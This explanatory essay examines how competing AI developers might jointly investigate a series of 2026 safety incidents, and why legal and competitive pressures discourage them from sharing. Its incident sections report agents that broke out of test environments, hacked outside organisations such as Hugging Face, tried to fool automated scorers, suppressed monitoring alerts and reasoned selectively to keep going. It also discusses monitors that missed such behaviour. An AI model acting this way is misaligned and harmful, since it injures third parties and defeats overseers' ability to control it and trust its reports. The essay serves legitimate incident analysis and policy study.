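# Joint investigations of AI safety incidents by competing developers

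## What a joint investigation is, and the 2026 incidents that raise the question

A joint investigation of an AI safety incident is an inquiry in which two or more competing developers contribute evidence, under agreed rules, to one set of findings. The developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. They compete hard for customers, staff and investors. They also train and test their models in broadly similar ways, sometimes using the same outside firm for testing, so a failure at one is often a warning for the rest.

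Joint investigations have no established procedure. When an AI model does damage, its developer usually investigates alone and decides what to publish. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. By the end of September, the developers, one of the victims, a testing firm and researchers from two nonprofits had published accounts of what went wrong. Some of those accounts disagree, and no common set of findings reconciles them.

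### Incidents, near misses and root causes

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or a failure of the safeguards around it, causes serious harm or could easily have done so. An incident that causes no serious harm is a near miss, and often only luck prevented the harm. In late June 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, using software tools) took control of some of the company's internal software during a test. The software went down under the load on 4 July, but no one outside the company was harmed. A week after the outage, agents taking the same kind of test were inside another company's production systems.

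After an incident, engineers write a postmortem, which describes what happened, why it happened, and what will change. Explaining why it happened is the hard part. A root cause is a condition whose absence would have prevented the event and others like it, whereas a trigger is what set off that particular event. An internet connection left open by mistake explains how a model reached the outside world, but not why it attacked what it found there. An incident can have several root causes, and people who agree on exactly what happened can still disagree about which cause matters most.

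*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's misbehaviour into those in the system (such as dangerous material in its training data), in its context (such as hostile instructions planted in something it reads) and in its cognition (such as misunderstanding the request). To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. For a modern agent, the most informative log is the transcript, which records the model's actions and the responses it received during one run. Transcripts often include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The developer holds most of these records, and whoever ran the test holds some.

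In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, set out what a proper inquiry should establish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR first wants to know which models took part, under what conditions, and whether they would have gone further if circumstances had allowed. It then wants to know whether the root cause of the misbehaviour lies in particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR thinks outsiders would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expects this to take weeks or months, though a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

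### Five arrangements

By default, the developer of a model that misbehaved investigates the incident itself. It collects its own logs, questions its own staff and decides what to publish. It has better access than anyone else, but also the most reason to prefer a mild conclusion.

In a parallel investigation, several organisations investigate the same or similar events at the same time, and each reaches its own findings. They may talk often and thank one another in print, but the investigation is still parallel if nobody is responsible for combining the evidence and resolving contradictions.

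A third-party investigator is a body outside the developers that examines their evidence and writes its own findings. Its usefulness depends largely on what the developers let it see and publish. In reciprocal testing, two developers test each other's models, which they can do even if no incident has occurred.

In a joint investigation, competitors pool evidence about something that actually happened, under rules they have agreed on, and stand behind one set of findings. The findings can record a disagreement. Rivals could also hand their transcripts to a third-party investigator to write the findings, as long as all of that evidence goes into one account of the event. Cooperation between a developer and its victim or supplier does not qualify, though it can be very useful, as the first of the 2026 cases shows.

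### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public report of the incident. It said that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure, that the company did not know which model had powered the attack, and that it had contacted law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was meant to be sealed. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

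In late August OpenAI published a follow-up technical report that traces the events back to the spring. The timeline below lists its dates alongside Hugging Face's.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs try to get past network restrictions and begin leaving one another messages | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the access | |
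| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and reports a flaw to its maker, JFrog | |
| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resume; agents reach the internet again the next day | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Detects and contains the intrusion in the week of 13 July |
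| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert points to odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems; staff see no link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and gets in touch | Confirms that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that an OpenAI server name appears in its own evidence |
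| 21 July | Discloses that its models were responsible | |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report | |

On 17 July, the two companies were in contact about the intrusion, but neither knew that one of them was the source. They established this three days later by comparing some credentials, a server name, and an account on a third company's service that appeared in both sets of evidence. Each might eventually have worked this out alone, but together they needed about a day from OpenAI's alert. Nothing they exchanged looks like a commercial secret.

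The earlier entries in the table show that people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem in May, in June and at the start of July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message exchange or its significance when they restarted the tests. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI did not mention the May and June signals or the outage in its July posts, perhaps because its investigators had not yet connected them. As a result, a reader in July would have thought the trouble began that month, and a rival checking its own logs for similar warning signs would not have known to look for the small ones.

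Several parties investigated different parts of the incident. Hugging Face examined its own infrastructure with outside forensic specialists and used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models from the large developers, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an openly available model on its own machines. With help from the security company CrowdStrike, OpenAI reconstructed what its agents had done. It also contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem.

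OpenAI let outsiders from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, investigate the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the training episodes in May, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the signals from that month. They also did not cover the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of its inquiry or its planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

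Within their scope, the outsiders reached a different explanation of the agents' behavior from OpenAI's. In July, OpenAI had described agents trying to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and that many already believed their tasks were impossible. This matters for the remedy, because hiding the answer key more carefully does little to stop an agent from fooling the scorer.

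By the definitions above, the Hugging Face case was a parallel investigation, with a third-party investigation of one part of it. No competitor of OpenAI contributed evidence.

### One supplier, several developers

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to search its own records for similar incidents. It began within two days, on 23 July, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, covering six runs and three models, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

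All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks on behalf of their developers. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

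In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a second pass used Claude to review those. Anthropic reports in its September assessment that this process found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

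Finding the known cases again is a fair check on the method, but it doesn't show how many cases remain unknown. The reviewer in the second pass also belonged to the same family of models as the ones under review. The fourth incident surfaced only when Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outside organization, METR, after it had finished its own search and published the result. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

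Irregular had other customers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as the developers whose models compromised outside organisations while being tested at Irregular. The news passed between developers through Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that its model had attacked a real website whose domain happened to match the name of the fictional target.

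Meta's case became public a day later. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes a short statement in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service, much as in the cases already reported. Meta said it was still investigating. The public learned the model's name, Muse Spark 1.1, from unnamed sources cited by another news outlet. Meta disclosed the least of the three developers, which left its rivals with less information to compare with their own cases.

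Irregular told Axios that its own inquiry was still under way on 30 July (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). It published its findings in August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The company had chosen a fictional name without noticing that it matched an obscure real domain. In a handful of runs, models from a few of its customers targeted the real site, although their instructions gave addresses for the target inside the simulation. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, which helps explain why nobody spotted them.

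Irregular's account does not quite match Anthropic's. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and treats all the later disclosures as the same underlying issue. Anthropic describes three scenarios with different victims, only one of which involved the coincidence of names. Irregular wrote that it would focus mainly on that incident, so the two companies may be counting different things. They also draw opposite conclusions about the models. Irregular saw nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the real site had weak defences and most frontier models could easily have broken into it. Anthropic came to have serious concerns about one of its own models, as the next part describes.

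Only Irregular was in a position to see runs by several developers' models in the same environment. It deliberately published its report after its customers had commented publicly, and it named no customers and gave no breakdown by model. A supplier has obvious commercial reasons for such discretion. Irregular itself concluded that organisations need a framework for sharing transcripts, set up before anything goes wrong.

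Another incident, unconnected with Irregular, involved models from two rival developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began an exercise on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI reports that models went out of bounds in 19 events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests. In one of the two OpenAI events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public view. OpenAI's two events look like a near miss, and one developer's transcripts would not make full sense without the other's.

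### How Anthropic's first account changed

On 30 July Anthropic judged that faults in the harness and in operations explained its incidents better than an alignment failure did. (The harness is the software around a model that lets it act; an alignment failure is one in which the model's own dispositions are at fault.) It argued that the models had been told nothing around them was real and had behaved accordingly. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped once it realised that its target was real. It also distinguished its case from OpenAI's, on the grounds that Claude had used access that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment.

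A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. By September, the company had dropped the July interpretation and identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

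The change came from new experiments in which Anthropic's researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and altered the evidence. Given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were far more likely to recognise a real system. The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most re-runs of its transcript, so the original decision may have been luck. The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, did somewhat better on one point. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often once the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

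Anthropic acknowledged that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it had made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Nothing suggests bad faith, and the company publicly corrected itself even though the correction was unfavourable to it. It still regards the incidents as narrow in scope, with no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence, and does not see them as a new kind of misalignment.

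But only Anthropic was in a position to correct the July judgement, which rested for two months on transcripts and models that the company controlled. An outsider could have found the reasoning thin, since a written chain of thought is weak evidence of why a model acts as it does, but could not have run the experiment that overturned it. The first account also compared Anthropic favourably with a competitor when nobody had examined both companies' evidence. By September the contrast had narrowed, since recklessness in pursuit of a test result is a fair description of both cases.

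OpenAI also revised its first account of the agents' motive and of how far back the warning signs went. Two companies are a small sample, but both published quickly, were broadly right about what their models had done, and had to revise their explanations of why. Early disclosure is still worth having, because Anthropic would not have begun its search when it did without OpenAI's. But treating a first account as a finding on root causes, or letting it close the inquiry, would be a mistake.

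### Two precedents that fall short

Rival developers have examined each other's models before. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could run its tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse, and that o3 did as well as Claude or better on many measures. OpenAI found that the Claude models held firmly to their developer's instructions and declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

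This was reciprocal testing rather than an incident investigation, as there was no event to explain. Each company tested the other's finished models from the outside, without access to its transcripts, staff or training data, and wrote its own report. Such tests can show that a model tends to misbehave in a given situation, but they cannot reconstruct what happened during a particular weekend in July or trace it to a training run. The exercise did show that two competitors could agree on access, publish criticism of each other and remain on speaking terms.

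A second precedent is closer in one way, because four competitors gave confidential evidence to the same outsider. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied METR with their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The Decoder reports that it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. However, METR was assessing risk across the industry, not investigating a single event.

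### Questions that need more than one company's evidence

The largest of these is whether similar training produces similar misconduct at several developers, and there are hints that it does. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Its well-known weakness is reward hacking, where the model gets the reward without doing the task.

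Anthropic tested the connection by training a model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew models could cheat. The trained model broke out of simulated test environments and attacked simulated third parties, in scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluation.

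Tasks with no legitimate solution appear in both companies' accounts. OpenAI's trouble in May began when an agent was accidentally given a task it could not complete. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat in July had usually received impossible tasks. Anthropic lists impossible training environments among the factors that contributed disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

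That is only suggestive. In Anthropic's experiment, another model simulated every response from the outside world, and the flawed environments were Anthropic's own. When Anthropic searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single root cause. OpenAI's research model had its own history of training for persistence and for collaboration between agents. To find out whether there was a common cause, someone would have to look for the same defects in both companies' training data, using the same criteria, and then run both companies' models through the same scenarios.

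It is also unclear how much of the misconduct came from the models and how much from the test. Irregular's records come close to a natural experiment, because several developers' models encountered the same invented name and the same real website. If they all misbehaved at about the same rate, the test environment was probably the main cause. A developer whose models misbehaved far more often than the others would need to explain why. Irregular published only a single figure, fewer than 1 in 10,000, which cannot distinguish these possibilities, and no developer can make the comparison from its own runs alone.

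The remedies raise the same difficulty. OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that one type, which also reads the chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. OpenAI's monitor may be better, or its agents may have been easier to catch because they wrote so openly about what they were doing. Running each company's monitor on the other's transcripts would do much to show which explanation is right.

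## Competitive pressure and liability: why a developer might stay silent

OpenAI could hardly have kept its July incident secret, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Anthropic disclosed its own incident even though no victim had complained, which counts against the standard argument that competing developers will hide their failures. That argument still deserves attention, partly because most near misses have no victim outside the company who could report them. For example, OpenAI's agents brought down some of its internal software on 4 July, and the public did not hear about it until August.

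The argument has four premises:

1. The developer that discloses an incident bears the cost. It spends staff time, embarrasses itself and gives material to anyone who wants to sue.
2. Most of the benefit goes to others. The developer already knows what went wrong, while a rival that reads the account can fix the same fault without suffering the incident.
3. A rival's gain may be the developer's loss. A competitor that avoids a month of spoiled training runs may release its next model sooner and take customers.
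4. Nobody pays developers to share with one another or compels them to, so each decides by its own costs and benefits.

If all this is true, developers will share less than is good for the public, and often less than is good for themselves.

Developers would have a reason to stay silent even if they were not rivals, because everyone wants the lessons from incidents and nobody wants to bear the burden of providing them. A binding agreement to exchange lessons would solve this free-rider problem. Rivalry makes the problem worse, because developers may then not want the agreement.

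### Two economic models

Economists studied this problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to tell one another about break-ins. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more, and falls further if the other firm shares a fraction of its security information. That information helps more if the other firm has spent more. Each firm minimises *PL + x*, where *P* is its chance of a breach, *L* is the loss a breach would cause, and *x* is its spending.

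Two of the assumptions favor sharing. Passing on information costs the firm nothing directly, and *L* does not depend on whether the rival also suffers a breach. Gordon and colleagues note that a firm that profited from its rival's breaches would have an obvious reason to withhold information. They exclude that reason to look for subtler ones.

In the model, each firm's total costs fall if someone enforces sharing. Security may improve or worsen, because a firm that receives free help spends less of its own money on security. In one numerical example, the chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. But if the firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing.

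The simplest version of the model shows why. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each firm would spend 10 on its own, and that when a firm shares, half of its spending protects the other firm as well. If both share, each spends about 6.7 and is as safe as if it had spent 10 alone. Now one firm stops sharing. The other loses its free help and goes back to spending 10. It is still sharing, so half of that protects the firm that stopped, which now needs to spend only 5. By sharing, a firm gives its rival a reason to spend less, and a rival that spends less has less to teach. (Strictly, a firm whose rival shares nothing loses nothing in this model by sharing, so one-sided sharing would be stable too. Any small cost of sharing rules that out.)

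Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. Whoever ran such a scheme would have to know how large each firm's losses were and how its spending affected its risk. Probably no one knows this about AI incidents yet.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms that sell competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm directly, since news of a breach can leak and drive customers away, some to the rival. But customers also have more confidence in a firm that learns from its competitor, so sharing can increase demand.

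When one firm shares information, its rival's product becomes more attractive and the rival can charge more, which lets the first firm charge more too. Weaker price competition benefits firms most when their products are close substitutes, so Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that fiercer competitors have more reason to share. Sharing by one firm also encourages the other to share and invest. A firm that moves first expects this response, so it shares more than it otherwise would.

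This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first small amount of sharing is worth its cost, which guarantees some sharing. They also assume that shared information increases demand, and show that if it reduces demand, nobody shares. When security costs grow with sales, sharing lowers the rival's costs and makes it more likely to cut prices, which weakens the incentive to share. Even in the favourable case, firms share less than would be best for society, and some of their gain comes from customers paying higher prices.

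The models differ mainly in how the rival responds to help. In one it relaxes its own efforts, and in the other it invests more and charges more. Either could describe AI developers, since a frank postmortem might persuade business customers that the industry learns from its mistakes or that no developer's agents are safe to use. Both models also assume that an outsider causes the breach. In the 2026 incidents the developer's own AI model did the damage, so a developer that gives an honest account is partly admitting fault, and sharing probably hurts it more than it would in either model.

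### A worked game

A simple game with invented numbers shows how these forces combine. Two developers have each had an incident, and each decides whether to share what it learned. A developer that shares pays a cost *c* and loses *r* because its rival grows stronger. It gives the rival a benefit *b*, and it reduces a danger common to both, which is worth *s* to each of them. The payoffs are then:

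- *b + 2s − c − r* to each if both share
- *s − c − r* to a developer that shares alone
- *b + s* to a developer that stays silent while the other shares
- 0 to each if neither shares

A developer that switches from silence to sharing gains *s* and loses *c + r*, whatever the rival does, so sharing is the better choice only if *s* exceeds *c + r*. Mutual sharing beats mutual silence if *b + 2s* exceeds *c + r*, which is a much easier condition to meet. When *c + r* falls between *s* and *b + 2s*, each developer does better by staying silent, even though both would be better off if both shared. The table sets *b* = 4 and *s* = 2 throughout.

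| Costs | Each, if both share | Lone sharer | Lone recipient | Each, if neither shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 5, *r* = 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| *c* = 5, *r* = 4 | −1 | −7 | 6 | 0 |
| *c* = 1, *r* = 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

With *c* = 5 and *r* = 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so both end up with 0, although each would get 3 if both shared. Both would therefore sign a contract that bound them both to share.

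Raising *r* to 4 makes mutual sharing worse for each developer than mutual silence, so neither would sign even a perfectly enforceable agreement. The public might still want them to share, because the game includes only the value of the reduced danger to the two firms, not its value to everyone else whose systems their agents might break into.

With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, each developer shares without a contract, and would do so even if the other stayed silent.

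The benefit *b* to the rival doesn't make sharing more attractive to a developer unless the rival gives something in return. The problem gets worse with more developers. If there were five in the first case and one shared alone, it would lose 3 while each of the other four gained 6. If it stayed silent to avoid that loss, the group would forgo a net gain of 21.

Two developers can have reason to keep sharing if they play the first case repeatedly. Suppose each shares until the other fails to. A developer that keeps sharing gets 3 every round, while one that defects gets 6 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is then worthwhile if each developer values the next round at least half as much as the current one. But this works only if a developer can tell when its rival has hidden an incident, which it usually can't do with near misses.

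### What lawsuits add to the cost

Of the four quantities, courts and prosecutors affect *c* most directly. In the cheapest case in the table, a developer keeps sharing voluntarily until *c* rises above 1.5. Between 1.5 and 7.5, the two developers are back in the prisoner's dilemma, and above 7.5 they would both rather stay silent. A serious prospect of litigation could easily raise *c* above 7.5.

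OpenAI faced legal demands within two weeks of its announcement. In early August, State attorneys general (2026) wrote that, judging by "facts already in the public record", OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve everything related to the intrusion. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* lists 15 Republican signatories and quotes their warning of court sanctions if records went missing. According to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the intrusion until it could show they were under control.

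On 24 August Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident by reference to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical timeline. Three of its 16 requests quote OpenAI's post, so the company had to produce files about statements it had published voluntarily. But another request quotes a Reuters story, which shows that silence would not have kept every detail from the investigators.

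The subpoena requires OpenAI to produce every relevant document it holds, whoever wrote it, and gives competitors as one example. OpenAI must include earlier drafts and keep supplying new material as it obtains it. If Anthropic sent OpenAI a frank memo comparing their two incidents, the memo could end up with Alabama's lawyers. The subpoena also calls for the names of all staff who have raised concerns about the safety of any model testing, along with the related documents. The attorneys general had asked for protection for OpenAI's staff, but an engineer who knows about that request may still hesitate to put a doubt in writing.

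California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants financial penalties and a court order changing how the company works. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's case draws on two of OpenAI's own publications, an October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and a November research report on how more capable models are harder to supervise. No court has ruled on the allegations.

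OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He has a point, and a rival that saw this might well decide to publish less. But OpenAI's case was more serious than the others on record, with hundreds of agents involved and warning signs going back to May.

The complaint also criticizes OpenAI for secrecy. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of all the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. So litigation also increases what a developer stands to lose by staying silent. Let *k* be the expected loss from hiding an incident, meaning the chance that it comes out anyway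 multiplied by the extra damage if it does. Sharing is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if *s + k* exceeds *c + r*. In the first case in the table, *k* must exceed 3.

The trouble is that *k* is high for an attack on an outside company and low for a near miss that only a few employees saw. Lawsuits like California's may therefore get developers to say more about incidents that were going to come out anyway, and less about the rest. And nothing in *k* rewards a developer for telling its rivals in particular. It can satisfy a regulator with a confidential report that no competitor ever reads. (Subscribers have separately sued several developers under competition law, which puts a price on talking to rivals at all.)

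### Privilege and the Capital One ruling

A company that expects a lawsuit will try to put its internal investigation under legal privilege. In US law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its advisers prepare because they anticipate litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, and emailing a transcript to a lawyer does not make it privileged. A developer can hope to protect its analysis of which failures mattered and who should have caught them, which is the part its rivals could learn most from.

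Even this protection is uncertain, as the bank Capital One discovered. In 2019 an intruder took data on about 106 million of its customers and applicants. Capital One already had a contract with the security company Mandiant for help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do much the same work, but at the lawyers' direction and reporting to them. When customers sued, the bank argued that Mandiant's report was work product.

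In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 data breach, and a district judge upheld the order the following month. The test was whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even without the prospect of litigation, and the court found that it would have. Mandiant's services were nearly the same as under its contract with the bank from before the breach, and the bank had first paid for them as a business expense rather than a legal one. The bank had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for ordinary business reasons.

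In 2015, by contrast, a judge let the retailer Target withhold most of the disputed material because it had run two investigations, one for ordinary business and another to inform its lawyers. Still, the unfortunate lesson for companies from the Capital One decision is that a report is easier for an opponent to obtain when many people find it useful.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches. They found that lawyers often direct the technical investigation and restrict what the investigators write. Some lawyers tell forensic firms not to produce a written report, or to leave out recommendations for improving security. Lawyers also limit who may see the findings, which can exclude the company's own security staff and its insurers. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident investigations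 whether or not a lawyer runs them, and in exchange requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. Aviation has a version of this bargain, since US law keeps the safety board's accident reports out of damages suits.

It is hard to tell how much of this happened at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's 37 pages were almost all text and left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. OpenAI had more to fear in court, which may be why it wrote more cautiously, but it may also have had security or commercial reasons. It also gave the researchers from METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, which a company determined to disclose as little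 as possible would not have done.

Joint investigations also put attorney–client privilege at risk, because a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the privilege in it. US courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but they disagree about how broad it is, and a shared wish to build safer models may not qualify. Work-product protection is harder to lose, since it generally survives disclosure unless the document goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one. But two developers that used the same testing firm could easily become adversaries if each blamed the other, or the firm. The safest course for them would be to share facts but not their lawyers' analysis, which would leave the joint inquiry to do its own.

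### Duties to investors

Publicly traded companies must tell investors about some of their problems, which might force AI incidents into the open. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but may omit technical details that would hamper its response.

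The rule fits AI incidents badly because it defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information. It could cover agents that seize control of their developer's internal software, but it is much less clear that it would cover Meta's case, in which the model broke into somebody else's service. Such a break-in may also be too small to matter to investors in a company of Meta's size, even if other developers would want to know about it.

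Under general securities fraud law, silence carries less legal risk than a misleading partial account. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. OpenAI and Anthropic both published early explanations in July that they later had to revise. An honest mistake is not fraud, but a cautious lawyer would still point out that a company can avoid having to make such corrections by saying nothing.

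A company about to list its shares faces stricter rules, because its registration documents must include every material fact the law requires. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reported that OpenAI had filed for a stock-market listing in June, shortly before a coalition of 42 states served it with an earlier subpoena. When the Hugging Face intrusion came to light a month later, OpenAI therefore had good reason to publish, but also to have lawyers review the text first. Investors and rivals need different information, so a filing can correctly state the likely cost of an incident without giving another developer any idea what to look for in its own logs.

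### Why developers shared anyway

Despite these pressures, Anthropic searched its records and published within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. The game suggests possible reasons, though these are guesses about motive. OpenAI's announcement had probably lowered *c* for everyone else, since the second developer to admit a fault attracts less attention than the first. It had also raised *k*, because regulators and journalists were now looking for similar cases. Anthropic's testing firm also worked for other developers, which might find the same fault. Anthropic could also present its case as milder than OpenAI's, and it did. This is a little like the pattern in Gal-Or and Ghose, where one firm's disclosure encourages another's, except that OpenAI did not go first in the hope that others would follow. Meta faced the same circumstances a few days later and released only a short statement.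 Three developers in one summer are too few to show which response is typical.

Rivals also asked OpenAI for more details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the competing developer Thinking Machines. He wanted a detailed transcript, and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour. Michele Catasta, president of the AI coding company Replit, said the whole industry should prepare for more such incidents. These requests are good evidence that *b* is large, but they reveal little about whether the people making them would share their own transcripts. They give up nothing by asking, and the theory predicts that everyone will want to receive such information.

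OpenAI's response is better evidence. On 24 July, before the attorneys general wrote to it, OpenAI promised a technical report, and it published the report two days after Alabama issued its subpoena. In the report, OpenAI said that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry". The legal threat may have affected the wording, but it did not stop OpenAI from publishing.

Concern for reputation probably explains some of this. A developer that reports its own failure can choose the timing, describe the remedy at the same time, and avoid the accusation of a cover-up. These benefits are greatest when the news would have come out anyway, so they add most to *k* where *k* is already high. Concern for reputation also favours a polished public account over the dull and embarrassing details that would help another company's engineers.

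The common danger may be a stronger reason. If one developer's agents did serious damage to a hospital or a bank, all the developers could expect new restrictions and frightened customers, and their own staff and systems would be at risk from one another's agents. Developers that believe this should assign a high value to *s*, and in the game a high enough *s* makes sharing worthwhile on its own. But *s* measures only the danger that one more disclosure removes, which may be small even when the total danger is very large. A developer that fears a catastrophe can therefore still doubt that publishing its July logs would do much to prevent one.

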